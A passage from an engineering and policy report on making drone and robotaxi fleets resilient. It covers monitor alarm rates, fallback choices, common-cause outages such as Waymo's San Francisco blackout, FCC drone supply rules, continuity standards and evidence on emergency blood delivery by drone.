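The results also varied with the kind of disturbance. In heavy simulated fog, the monitor that looked for unusual images caught nearly all the errors, but only by rejecting about 95% of the images. With one kind of moderate blur, it missed about 85% of the errors. An unusual image is therefore an unreliable sign that the model is wrong. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

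The storm drone could ignore its camera and fall back on another sensor, but if only the camera can detect people in the landing field, the drone would then land with no way of detecting them. The company could add a thermal camera, or have the drone return to a fenced base where nobody should be standing.

### Choosing a minimum risk condition

Each of these fallbacks is safe in some places and dangerous in others, so the company needs a method for choosing among them. One stage of SACE deals with operation outside the intended context. There, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to describe what the machine may meet outside that context and analyse which situations are hazardous. One of their examples is a drone that severe weather blows out to sea. If its fallback for a lost link is to land, it will come down in the water.

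Often the best response is to return to the operating context quickly. For example, an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep should rise. This does not work when the surroundings have changed, as when a car is caught in extreme weather. The developer then has to define other behaviour that keeps the risk low. Hawkins and colleagues compare this behaviour with the safe modes of a satellite, in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands.

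The machine may recognise the boundary of its operating context too late, or react when it has not reached it. Sometimes it must rely on an indirect measurement. For example, a drone without a wind sensor can estimate the wind from how far it has to tilt to hold its position. The machine can also hand control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that a supervisor who misunderstands what the machine is doing may override a safe response with a dangerous one.

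A rough calculation can help to compare the options. Suppose a gust has carried the storm drone over the village, 300 metres from open farmland, and its position estimate is still good. Landing in the street might have a 1 in 50 chance (an invented figure) of hitting somebody. Flying to the farmland at 15 metres per second takes 20 seconds. If the drone loses control once in 1,000 hours, the chance of that happening on the way is about 1 in 180,000. Even if the gust had made a failure a thousand times more likely, the chance would be about 1 in 180, and not every crash would hit a person. Flying out is therefore safer in this case, although landing immediately seems more cautious.

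The appropriate minimum risk condition changes if the drone has lost its position and may fly deeper into the village, so the company needs several for one route.

| Where the drone is | Least risky response, probably | What the response depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Over open farmland | Land | Detecting people below |
| Beside the conductors | Back away, then land or return | A working obstacle sensor |
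| Over the village, with a good position | Leave by the shortest way, then land | Enough battery power |
| Over the village, without a position | Land on the clearest ground in view, with a parachute if control fails | A usable camera and enough height for the parachute |

### Missed alarms and false trips

Khatiri and colleagues tested whether a monitor could predict dangerous flights from hesitation. They trained it on the commands from steady flights, so that erratic commands would produce a high score. Most steady flying scored below 0.05, with a maximum of 0.4, and they set the alarm threshold at 0.3. They averaged the score over four consecutive time windows because an ordinary turn could cause a brief peak.

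In a set of simulated flights that often ended badly, the monitor flagged 120 of 138 unsafe flights. In a more varied set, it flagged only 13 of 25. It gave false alarms on about 10% of the safe flights in both sets. On average, the first warning came 42 to 50 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle. The simulations had two box-shaped obstacles and no wind, so the figures may be quite different beside a real power line in gusty weather.

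Damage to the drone itself can also trigger an alarm. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) applies statistics from particle physics to drone faults. It reports that using a more sensitive threshold to raise the detection rate for damaged blades from 80% to 95% more than tripled the false alarm rate.

| Monitor | Problems caught | Problems missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|
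| Hesitation near obstacles, flights that often ended badly (Khatiri and colleagues) | 87% | 13% | 10% of safe flights |
| Hesitation near obstacles, varied flights (Khatiri and colleagues) | 52% | 48% | 10% of safe flights |
| Three runway monitors together (Dario and colleagues) | 48% | 52% | 39% of correctly handled images |
| Blade damage, less sensitive threshold (*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*) | 80% | 20% | 20% |
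| Blade damage, more sensitive threshold (*HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*) | 95% | 5% | 69% |

The blade-damage paper considers a 20% false alarm rate acceptable because a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm means that a mechanic inspects the drone after it lands, but it would hardly work if every alarm forced the drone down in the nearest field.

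A lower threshold would still miss some unsafe flights. In between 11% and 36% of the unsafe flights in Khatiri and colleagues' two sets, the drone flew towards the obstacle without significant hesitation. Detecting those flights requires different information, such as the distance to the obstacle.

False alarms become a bigger problem when unsafe flights are rare. In the set where flights often ended badly, about a quarter of flights were unsafe and roughly three out of four alarms were correct. If only one in 1,000 real flights were unsafe and the monitor had the same error rates, it would probably catch that flight but also give about 104 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

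Even then, stopping at every alarm could be worthwhile if an unsafe flight did at least 120 times as much harm as an abandoned one. An unsafe flight near houses might do that much harm, especially if "unsafe" meant a likely crash. In Khatiri and colleagues' study, however, a flight could count as unsafe because the drone passed too close to an obstacle. Over an empty field, stopping at every alarm would probably do more harm than good, particularly while a village is waiting for its electricity.

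The company can therefore use different thresholds along the route, with the most cautious ones near the village. It can also begin with a mild response, because forty seconds of warning is enough for the drone to slow down, back away and try again. The drone needs to abandon the flight only if the hesitation continues. At a geofence there is no time for this, because the drone gets 15 metres closer to the houses every second.

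## Keeping the service running when many things fail at once

If one storm drone lands early, the others can usually finish its part of the line. But if a mobile mast fails and all five drones land, the inspection stops, even though every drone may have behaved safely. Monitors and fallbacks on individual drones cannot prevent this, so the company also has to plan for the service as a whole.

### Setting the targets

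The company first sets a minimum service level, the least it must deliver during a disruption. It then sets the longest tolerable outage, which is how long the service can stay below that level before the harm becomes unacceptable. The recovery time is how long the company plans to take to return to the minimum level. It has to be shorter than the longest tolerable outage so that there is time to try something else if the first attempt fails.

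Suppose the company wants to inspect the whole 40-kilometre line within four hours of a call. (All the storm fleet's figures here are invented.) A drone can cover about 10 kilometres in that time by making three half-hour flights and charging in between, so the company needs four drones. It decides the inspection service can be down for six hours at most, because after that the batteries in some villagers' medical equipment may run out. It therefore aims to recover within three hours.

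### Why a spare drone helps less than expected

Availability is the share of time for which a drone or a service is ready for use. If a company has five drones that fail independently and are each available 95% of the time, all five are ready 77.38% of the time (0.95⁵). Exactly four are ready 20.36% of the time (5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05). The company's service needs at least four drones, so it is available 97.7% of the time.

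But a single event, such as a bad software update, a dead mast or an official order, can ground all five drones at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several units or safeguards together. In November 2026, a California regulator took Waymo's driverless taxis off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Such an order stops every car, including those that are working properly.

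If a common cause grounds the whole storm fleet 2% of the time, the availability of the service falls to 95.8% (0.98 × 97.74%).

| Fleet, with four drones needed | Service available | Hours unavailable per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five drones, independent failures only | 97.7% | 198 |
| Five drones, with the common cause | 95.8% | 369 |
| Six drones, independent failures only | 99.8% | 20 |
| Six drones, with the common cause | 97.8% | 194 |

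A sixth drone removes only about half of the lost hours because of the common cause of failure, rather than the nine-tenths it would remove otherwise. For the same reason, no number of extra drones can bring the service above 98%.

The company could easily miss this in its records. Its logs would show each drone ready 93.1% of the time (0.95 × 0.98). An analyst who treated all failures as independent would calculate 95.9% for five drones, which is almost right, but 99.4% for six, when the true figure is 97.8%. The company therefore needs to record which drones were out of action at the same time, and why.

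A yearly average also doesn't show when outages happen or how long they last. If one storm in five knocks out the mobile network, the chance that the fleet is ready the morning after a storm is only about 78%. The company could lose 369 hours a year in 74 five-hour outages, all within its six-hour limit, or in a single outage of about 15 days.

### The San Francisco blackout

Few drone fleets are large enough to have failed publicly on this scale, but driverless taxis have. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

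Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, the car also asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed and waits for an answer, which normally takes little time. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, according to its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them.

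The city gave its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the city's emergency management, fire and police departments. The table combines times from the two filings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights are out, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way |
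| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to clear a street near a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
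| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. In its summary, the SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

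The city recorded 42 separate incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the city received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

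Waymo's figure probably overstates the disruption, while the city's probably understates it because city staff put emergency duties ahead of recording problem cars. The durations and locations of the stops would give a better measure. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

Accounts of the cause also differ. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also reports that the cars lost contact when the 5G network failed. In the same report, engineering professor Billy Riggs argued that the cars could have pulled over without a connection if regulators had not required one. In its filing, Waymo blames the backlog of requests and does not mention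 a lost connection. Over 96% of the stops ended without a retrieval, which fits a slow queue better than a failed network, although both may have affected some cars.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The city's filing supports his view. During an earlier emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. The company therefore had six months' warning that its hotline could fail during an emergency.

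### How a small team falls behind

An invented example shows why the cars coped for hours and then stopped. A company has 500 vehicles and 20 remote staff, who each take one minute to answer a request, so the team can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day, each vehicle sends a request for help about once every five hours. The team receives about 100 requests an hour and is idle more than 90% of the time. In a blackout, each vehicle sends a request every ten minutes, so the team receives 3,000 an hour, two and a half times what it can answer.

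A waiting vehicle cannot send another request, so the queue stops growing once only 200 vehicles are still driving. Those 200 send 1,200 requests an hour, which is as many as the team can handle, while the other 300 stand still. Each vehicle now drives for ten minutes and then waits for fifteen. The fleet gets close to this state in about half an hour, so a manager who takes an hour to notice the surge and suspend the service will be too late; Waymo took about 55 minutes to do so.

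To keep up, the company would need more than 50 staff on duty, almost all of them idle on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If each vehicle sent a request only every half hour, the total would be 1,000 an hour, which the existing team could answer. Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that its cars send requests about dark traffic signals there less often. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in such requests, which should allow it to act earlier.

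Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. This ratio is hard to judge without the number of requests, since one person for every 25 vehicles was plenty in the example until the blackout. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that none of seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene. Regulators could instead ask companies how many requests they can answer per hour, and how many they would receive if every traffic light in a city failed.

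Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also propose extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. This makes sense because larger fleets produce larger surges. Backup staff would help only if they worked somewhere the same disaster could not reach.

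### What carries over to a drone fleet

It is sensible for one self-driving car to stop and request help when it can't tell what to do, but when hundreds did so at once, they blocked streets. The storm company's drones could cause the same problem on a smaller scale, for example by all hovering where a rescue helicopter needed to fly. The company should test each fallback with the whole fleet using it at once, and assign each drone its own landing place and altitude.

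Requests can also queue up when one remote supervisor handles several drones. If a failing mast causes all five drones to send help requests over a weak link, and each request takes two minutes to handle, the supervisor won't get to the fifth for eight minutes. A hovering drone may not have enough battery to wait that long, so the supervisor needs a way to send all five the same instruction at once, such as "return to base".

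The blackout increased demand for help and cut power to Waymo's own facilities. A storm can likewise damage the drones' base, and backup equipment there might fail at the same time as the network.

The electricity company is in a harder position than Waymo, which could ease congestion by suspending its service because its passengers could find other transport. If the electricity company suspends its drone flights, it loses the inspection when the village most needs it. However, a drone that has landed in a field rarely gets in anyone's way.

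A fault that every vehicle shares can also stop a fleet in good weather and with a working power grid. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan, and the police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The police reported no injuries, but Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway.

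### When a supplier or a government withdraws support

Drones also depend on a supply of new machines, parts and updates. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise almost any device that emits radio signals before anyone can sell it. Products on the FCC's national security "Covered List" cannot receive new authorisations. On 22 December 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list. Thubron's *The FCC just banned foreign-made drones from entering the US* lists batteries, motors, flight controllers and ground control stations among these components.

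Under the listing, owners may keep using drones they have bought, and dealers may still import and sell models that the FCC authorised earlier, according to the FCC's answers to common questions. Over time, though, a fleet's lost drones may become hard to replace. Suppose the storm company were American and lost one of its five drones in a crash after the model had gone out of production. If it could not find a compatible replacement, it would need all four remaining drones to work at once, and the availability of its service would fall from 95.8% to 79.8%.

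Further rules took effect on 13 October 2026. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, explains that the FCC now refuses to authorise many devices containing electronic parts from companies named on the list, wherever the device itself comes from. Manufacturers also may not change an authorised drone in a way that would put it on the list, for example by moving production abroad. Until 1 January 2029, waivers allow certain changes to foreign-made drones already on the market. After that, a drone might still be legal to fly even though its maker can no longer modify it.

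Buyers may find it hard to tell which products these rules affect. In October, the FCC blocked two products because they contained parts from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei. *Covered List Roundup*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that there is no central list of all the companies whose parts trigger the ban. The Covered List also includes foreign-made "advanced robotic devices", so operators of inspection robots may have the same difficulty. The FCC has granted its first waiver for changes to a robot.

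Some foreign-made drones are exempt, including those on the US defence department's list of cleared models. Drones assembled in the United States with at least 65% domestic content by value also qualify. ExecutiveGov's *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban* (2026) reports that both exemptions now run until 1 January 2028. *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (Dreid, 2026) reports that the FCC added further exemptions in November. An operator that relies on an exemption should keep track of when it expires.

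The FCC has also asked for comments on banning the import and sale of foreign "military-grade" drones, including models it has already authorised. The proposal could cover thermal cameras, laser scanners and docking stations, which are ordinary equipment for inspecting power lines. Drones already in use would be unaffected. According to an FCC fact sheet, the government argues that dependence on foreign drones weakens American manufacturers. More domestic production might eventually make supplies more secure, but for now the restrictions leave operators with fewer suppliers.

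Online services can become unavailable much faster than spare parts. A drone may need a remote server to plan its route, unlock its motors or store its pictures. In October 2025, a faulty address record at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other firms, disrupted many customers' services for much of a day. Two drone suppliers that rent from the same provider could fail together, so the storm company should find out where each supplier's servers are and whether its drones can still take off without a connection to them.

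The software that marks damage in the pictures may use a hosted AI model, which runs on its developer's computers. The developer can change the model, retire it or end the contract. If the company gets 60 days' notice but needs 90 days to choose and test another model, people would have to check the pictures themselves for 30 days. If a storm flight produces 4,000 pictures and each takes 15 seconds to check, one person would need nearly 17 hours, and four people just over four. To meet a six-hour limit, the company needs those four people to be trained and within reach. A sudden change to the model may be worse than a withdrawal, because the software would keep producing results but the company's tests would no longer apply to them.

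### Remedies and what they cost

The company can keep its maps, flight planning and image software on a computer at the drones' base, with its own radio link and a generator, so that it can fly without the public network or a remote server. But it then has to maintain the equipment, install security updates and test the generator. A private radio link may not reach the whole line, and a storm that floods the base will also disable the local equipment. A portable set in a van would be safer, provided someone keeps it charged.

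**Mixed suppliers.** Using two drone models can protect a service against a bad update to one of them, but it can reduce availability if the service needs more drones than one model provides. Suppose each model has a problem that grounds it 2% of the time, independently of the other, and the company needs four drones. With six drones of one model, the service is available 97.8% of the time. With three of each model, this falls to 95.8%, because a problem with either model leaves only three drones. If the company needs only three drones, the mixed fleet is available 99.4% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the single-model fleet.

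Each part of a mixed fleet must be able to provide the minimum service by itself. The company also pays for two sets of parts, training and safety evidence. Two models that use the same mobile network or flight controller can still fail from the same cause.

The number of spare parts a company needs depends on how long a new one takes to arrive. If its fleet breaks four motors a year and delivery takes three months, an average of one motor will break during the wait. With one spare, the company has a 26% chance of running out before the delivery arrives. With three spares, the chance is about 2%. This calculation assumes that motors break independently, so it underestimates the risk when a storm damages several drones at once. Batteries age on the shelf, so the company has to replace them even if it never uses them.

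Crews who inspect on foot need no authorisation from the FCC and no server. If a pair of line workers can inspect two kilometres an hour over rough ground, five pairs can cover the 40 kilometres in four hours, which meets the company's target. But the company may have bought drones partly to employ fewer people, and those who remain will forget the route and the signs of damage if they never patrol. It could keep the skill by doing one routine inspection in ten on foot. This takes working time and exposes people to some of the danger the drones were meant to remove, so the company should limit the training to patrols and avoid unnecessary climbing.

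The company can prepare for a disaster by discussing it around a table or rehearsing it in the field. A discussion costs little, and staff may discover that two teams both expect to use the same van, but they won't find out that the generator fails to start. San Francisco's dispatchers had a hotline to Waymo but learned how long they would have to wait only during an actual emergency. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials, and the city has asked regulators to require joint exercises.

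The storm company could run a useful exercise by cutting the link to all five drones over open country, with safeguards in place, and measuring how long the supervisor takes to regain control. The foot crews would start at the same time, without the drones' maps. On another day, the company could switch off the hosted model and see whether four people can sort the pictures in time. These exercises take drones and staff away from normal work. They also carry some risk, so it would be sensible to begin with two drones.

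### What the standards and laws require

ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity management, requires an organisation to work out how the harm from an interruption grows over time and to set time limits for restoring its important activities. The organisation must then assess the risks, prepare plans, and regularly exercise and revise them. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard. But the organisation chooses the scope of the certificate, so customers should read the scope before relying on it. An electricity company, for example, could be certified for its control room and have no plan for its drones.

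The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers organisations that provide essential services in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify them. Each organisation then has nine months from official notification to assess its risks, including its dependence on other sectors. It must also take measures to withstand and recover from incidents, and the directive mentions business continuity and alternative supply chains. Organisations must normally send the authorities a first report of a serious disruption within 24 hours. Organisations notified in summer 2026 have until spring 2027 to finish their first assessment, so there is little experience to judge the directive by.

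NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies to most medium-sized and large organisations in the sectors it lists. It requires them to manage risks to their networks and information systems, with measures that include backups, disaster recovery, crisis management and the security of their suppliers. They must also check whether these measures work. After a significant incident, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification.

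NIS2 would probably cover the storm company's drone link, cloud service and hosted model, if the company is large enough. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive would cover the wider effects of a storm, if the state has identified the company as critical. A small outside firm that flies the drones might be subject to neither directive, but its customer would have to consider it as a supplier.

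The two directives and ISO 22301 contain no specific test for an autonomous service. An organisation could satisfy all three with a general recovery plan, without ever cutting the link to its whole fleet as a test or counting the requests its supervisor would receive. This flexibility is reasonable in rules that also apply to hospitals and waterworks, but the operator has to design the test itself, and its regulator may not notice if it never does.

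California's rules for driverless vehicles are more specific. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV can also limit fleet size. Inspectors can measure whether companies meet the two time limits, and a drone regulator could set similar limits for a supervisor's response to a lost network.

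Digital Policy Alert records that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Three days later, stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. San Francisco's mayor responded by asking the state for separate standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

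## Emergency delivery by drone

The best-known evidence on emergency drone delivery is a 2022 study of blood deliveries in Rwanda by Nisingizwe and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Global Health*. Between March 2017 and December 2019, drones delivered 12,733 orders of blood products. The average delivery took 49.6 minutes, including preparation, according to a summary in *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*. This was 79 minutes faster than the estimated time by road and 98 minutes faster than the Google Maps estimate. *Using unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to improve access to blood* reports that the time saved ranged from 3 to 211 minutes across the facilities.

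The drone times came from real deliveries, but the road times were estimates. The researchers also found that, a year after the flights began, 67% fewer units of blood were expiring. They did not measure whether more patients survived.

A hypothetical example shows what must go right in an emergency drone delivery. The storm that damaged the power line has also blocked the road to a clinic beyond the village. A woman there is bleeding heavily after giving birth, and the clinic has used its last unit of red cells. A hospital 20 kilometres away has more blood and a delivery drone.

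### The priority decision

The World Health Organization sorts hospitals' blood needs into emergency, certain need and possible need. In an emergency, the blood has to arrive within 60 minutes. The main danger is that the drone is away on a routine run when the emergency call comes. In Rwanda, 60% of deliveries only topped up stocks, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda Is Using Drones to Improve Health Care*. The hospital can keep one drone back for emergencies, and it should measure delivery time from the clinic's call, not from take-off. The share of emergency orders that arrive within 60 minutes is better evidence than the average delivery time, because an average of 50 minutes can include many deliveries that took far longer.

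Delays on the ground can matter as much as flying speed. Staff at Rwanda's drone ports need less than ten minutes to pack and launch an order. *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, describes a British test with defibrillators in which 2 minutes 18 seconds passed between the call and take-off, about as long as the flight itself.

### Permission to fly in a disaster

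Ordinary approvals cover known operations, but a disaster requires new routes at short notice, in airspace crowded with rescue aircraft. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, the drone company Wing carried prescription medicines and baby formula from a Walmart in Marion, North Carolina, to a senior centre sheltering displaced people. Residents phoned the pharmacy, and a drone delivered their orders. The FAA gave Wing temporary approval to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to Popular Science's *Drones are playing a critical role in Milton and Helene recovery*.

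A delivery company with an exemption from the line-of-sight rule may still need permission to fly over a disaster area. The FAA can close the airspace there with a temporary flight restriction, which keeps out aircraft that are not part of the response. The agency has a fast procedure for authorizing flights that support emergency work.

A drone that has permission to enter a disaster area could still collide with a rescue helicopter. After Hurricane Helene, North Carolina's aviation division worked with the state's public safety department, the National Guard and the Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer flying organisation. They used drones, helicopters and aeroplanes to photograph areas that nobody could reach by road, according to Police1's *‘Drone-in-a-box’ technology to transform disaster response in North Carolina*. In such an operation, a coordinator can assign drones their own corridor and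 height, and tell their operators to land them when a helicopter needs the space. Evidence that this works would be a log of clearances, a record of close encounters, and a test of how quickly the drone operator can clear the airspace. Wing's flights show that the FAA can grant permission during a disaster, but they provide little evidence about collision risk.

Airspace restrictions can also be the main obstacle on ordinary days. *5G intelligent airport platform for UAV blood transport in Shenzhen China* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 549 days of a drone service that links blood centres with 15 hospitals. The service operated normally on 58% of those days. Airspace restrictions stopped flights on 152 days, bad weather on 59 and equipment failures on only two. The hospital in the storm case should therefore agree the clinic route and the people to call before the storm season.

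### Keeping the goods cold and intact

Hospitals normally store red cells between 2 and 6 °C. Transport limits are slightly looser and differ between countries. The UK limit in the table comes from JPAC, the committee that advises the UK's transfusion services. The limits set by the Council of Europe and AABB, an American blood-banking association, come from an earlier JPAC comparison.

| Rules | Goods | Limit during transport |
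|---|---|---|
| UK | Red cells going to a hospital | Surface up to 10 °C, once, for up to 12 hours |
| Council of Europe | Red cells | Up to 10 °C for 24 hours |
| AABB | Red cells | Up to 10 °C, with no time limit |
| China | Red cells | 2–10 °C |
| China | Platelets | 20–24 °C |
| China | Plasma | Below 0 °C |

Platelets and red cells therefore cannot share a compartment, and the material of the box affects the temperature inside. In Malaysian test flights with blood samples, the average temperature was 4.7 °C in a foam box, 11.5 °C in an aluminium one and 14.2 °C in a plastic one, according to *Influence of drone carriage material on maintenance of storage temperature*.

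Manufacturers usually require insulin and many vaccines to stay between 2 and 8 °C before use, and freezing can ruin them. North Carolina's aviation division wants to place drones loaded with medicines such as insulin beside roads before a storm. The medicines would have to stay cool for days, possibly after the electricity fails.

In Shenzhen, a sensor on the surface of the blood bag sends temperature readings to the control room. Ning and colleagues report no temperature deviations in 11,784 flights, but they analysed a sample of only 236 records. The sample included 102 records for red cells and 29 for plasma, none with a reported deviation. By the 3/n rule, deviations could still have occurred on up to about 3% of red-cell flights and 10% of plasma flights. The warmest plasma reading was 0 °C, although the limit is below zero. The service keeps a record for every flight, so it could check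 them all for deviations.

There is no equally clear limit for shock and vibration. University of Southampton's *Effects of drone flight on payload quality* reports that trials have been encouraging, but that they involved short flights and few samples and had no standard test method. One British experiment, *The effects of drone transportation on blood component quality* (2024), used ten identical pairs of red-cell packs, randomly assigning one pack in each pair to travel about 68 kilometres by drone and the other by road. Tests, including those for potassium levels and haemolysis (the destruction of red cells), found no harm from the flight, according to The Engineer's *Blood packs successfully delivered in NHSBT drone trial*. However, with only ten packs flown, the experiment could not rule out damage to as many as one pack in four.

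*Aerial Delivery Fresh Stored Blood Products* (2025), a US military guideline from the Joint Trauma System, cites studies in which properly packed blood remained usable after airdrops from 200 to 21,000 feet.

Padding largely determines how hard a parcel lands. If a parcel hits the ground at speed v and stops over a distance d, its average deceleration is v²/(2d). At 5 metres per second, 5 centimetres of padding gives about 25 times the acceleration of gravity, and 1 centimetre gives about 127 times. An operator can set a limit by dropping packed blood with a shock sensor inside and testing the blood for haemolysis. The same sensor would then show whether a real delivery stayed within the limit.

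### Route, drop and receipt

If the drone carrying the clinic's blood loses its link and lands in a field, the hospital should start a second delivery at once, for example by sending more blood in a vehicle that can get round the blocked road.

The evidence for this step is the share of requested deliveries that arrive, counting cancelled and abandoned flights among the requests. Ning and colleagues analysed only successful flights, so this share cannot be calculated from their total. In one Swedish service that Cheng and colleagues reviewed, drones completed 58 of 72 attempted defibrillator deliveries, or 81%. Some deliveries failed because the delivery mechanism was faulty or because the remote pilot could not confirm by camera that the site was safe.

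A dropped parcel could hit somebody at the clinic or land where nobody can reach it. Rwanda's drones drop parcels at a fixed site, but at a new site someone has to check that the ground is clear, signal the drone to release the parcel and collect it before anyone else does. *Demonstration of autonomous fixed‐wing drone delivery of prescribed medications in remote islands* lists these tasks among the unsolved problems for deliveries in Japan.

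The Swedish drones lowered defibrillators on a winch from 30 metres and sounded an alert. They placed 91% of the defibrillators within 15 metres of the patient, but only 37% within 5 metres. Heavier loads can greatly reduce accuracy. In Thai tests, the largest landing error grew from about 3 metres with no load to 28 metres with 2 kilograms and 195 metres with 4 kilograms. The hospital should test drops with the heaviest parcel it intends to send.

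Before the transfusion, clinic staff have to check the bag for damage, match the unit and blood group to the request and the patient, and read the temperature record. In Shenzhen, that record travels over the public 5G network, which a storm could disable. A temperature indicator on the box would still work. If the patient does not need the blood, the clinic may have to discard it, because under UK guidance red cells should, if possible, return to controlled storage less than 30 minutes after leaving it.

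The Shenzhen service counted a delivery as harmful if the blood exceeded its temperature limit, arrived too late to be of use or came in a damaged bag. It recorded no harmful deliveries. This is good evidence that the drones delivered usable blood on time, but the definition does not cover injuries a drone might cause to people along the way.

### Faster delivery and better outcomes

Ning and colleagues report that drones saved an average of 46.8 minutes at peak hours on Shenzhen's 18 routes. The road time includes the hospital vehicle's trip to the blood centre, while the drone time runs only from take-off to landing. If that trip takes half the road time, a van already waiting at the blood centre would be only about 12 minutes slower than the drone. The longer saving still applies to a hospital that must send its own vehicle. The drone routes cost 2.7 million yuan a year to rent, about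 twice what the blood centre spent on road transport.

In south-west London, drones have carried urgent samples from a health centre to a hospital laboratory since February 2026. The flight takes just over three minutes, compared with about 20 by road, according to Digital Health's *South west London expands NHS pathology drone deliveries* (2026). The pathology service says that more than 2,000 patients have benefited and that some routes cost up to 23% less than urgent couriers. Faster delivery helps a patient only if the laboratory tests the sample promptly and a doctor acts on the result.

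The strongest evidence on survival also comes from Rwanda. In *Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare*, Jeon, Lucarelli and colleagues studied 39 hospitals, 29 of which had joined the drone service, at different times, by June 2020. They compared changes at hospitals that had joined with changes at those that had not. Deaths in hospital fell by 51% among women with severe bleeding after childbirth and by 30% among trauma patients. For each hospital, this meant about one fewer death from bleeding every 20 months and one fewer from trauma every four months.

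Other improvements in Rwandan hospitals could have produced the same pattern, so Jeon and colleagues also examined deaths from three conditions that blood deliveries should hardly affect. They found no significant change for any of the three. This check is persuasive for acute respiratory infection, but the estimates for HIV/AIDS and diarrhoea are too uncertain to rule out a large fall in deaths.

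Comparing hospitals by distance provides better evidence that drone delivery reduced deaths from bleeding. The death rate from bleeding fell by about three percentage points at the quarter of hospitals closest to a drone port by flight time. It fell by only 0.4 points at the most distant quarter, which could easily be chance. The closer hospitals also gave more transfusions, particularly of platelets and plasma, which Rwandan hospitals cannot store. Hospitals far from a port received blood faster too, but survival there did not clearly improve.

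A weaker study, the preprint *Effectiveness of zipline's drones' delivery service in improving postpartum hemorrhage (PPH) management*, reached a similar figure. It compared 13 Rwandan hospitals in the year before and the year after the service began, and found 46% fewer deaths from bleeding, but it had no comparison group. It also reports that the likelihood of death fell 11.5-fold, which is hard to reconcile with a 46% drop in deaths.

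Successful drone delivery can also make hospitals more vulnerable. The Rwandan hospitals cut their stocks of red cells by 63% once they could order by drone. Smaller stocks reduce waste, but a hospital that made the same cut in a city where drones flew on only 58% of days would often have little blood in stock and no way to get more by drone.

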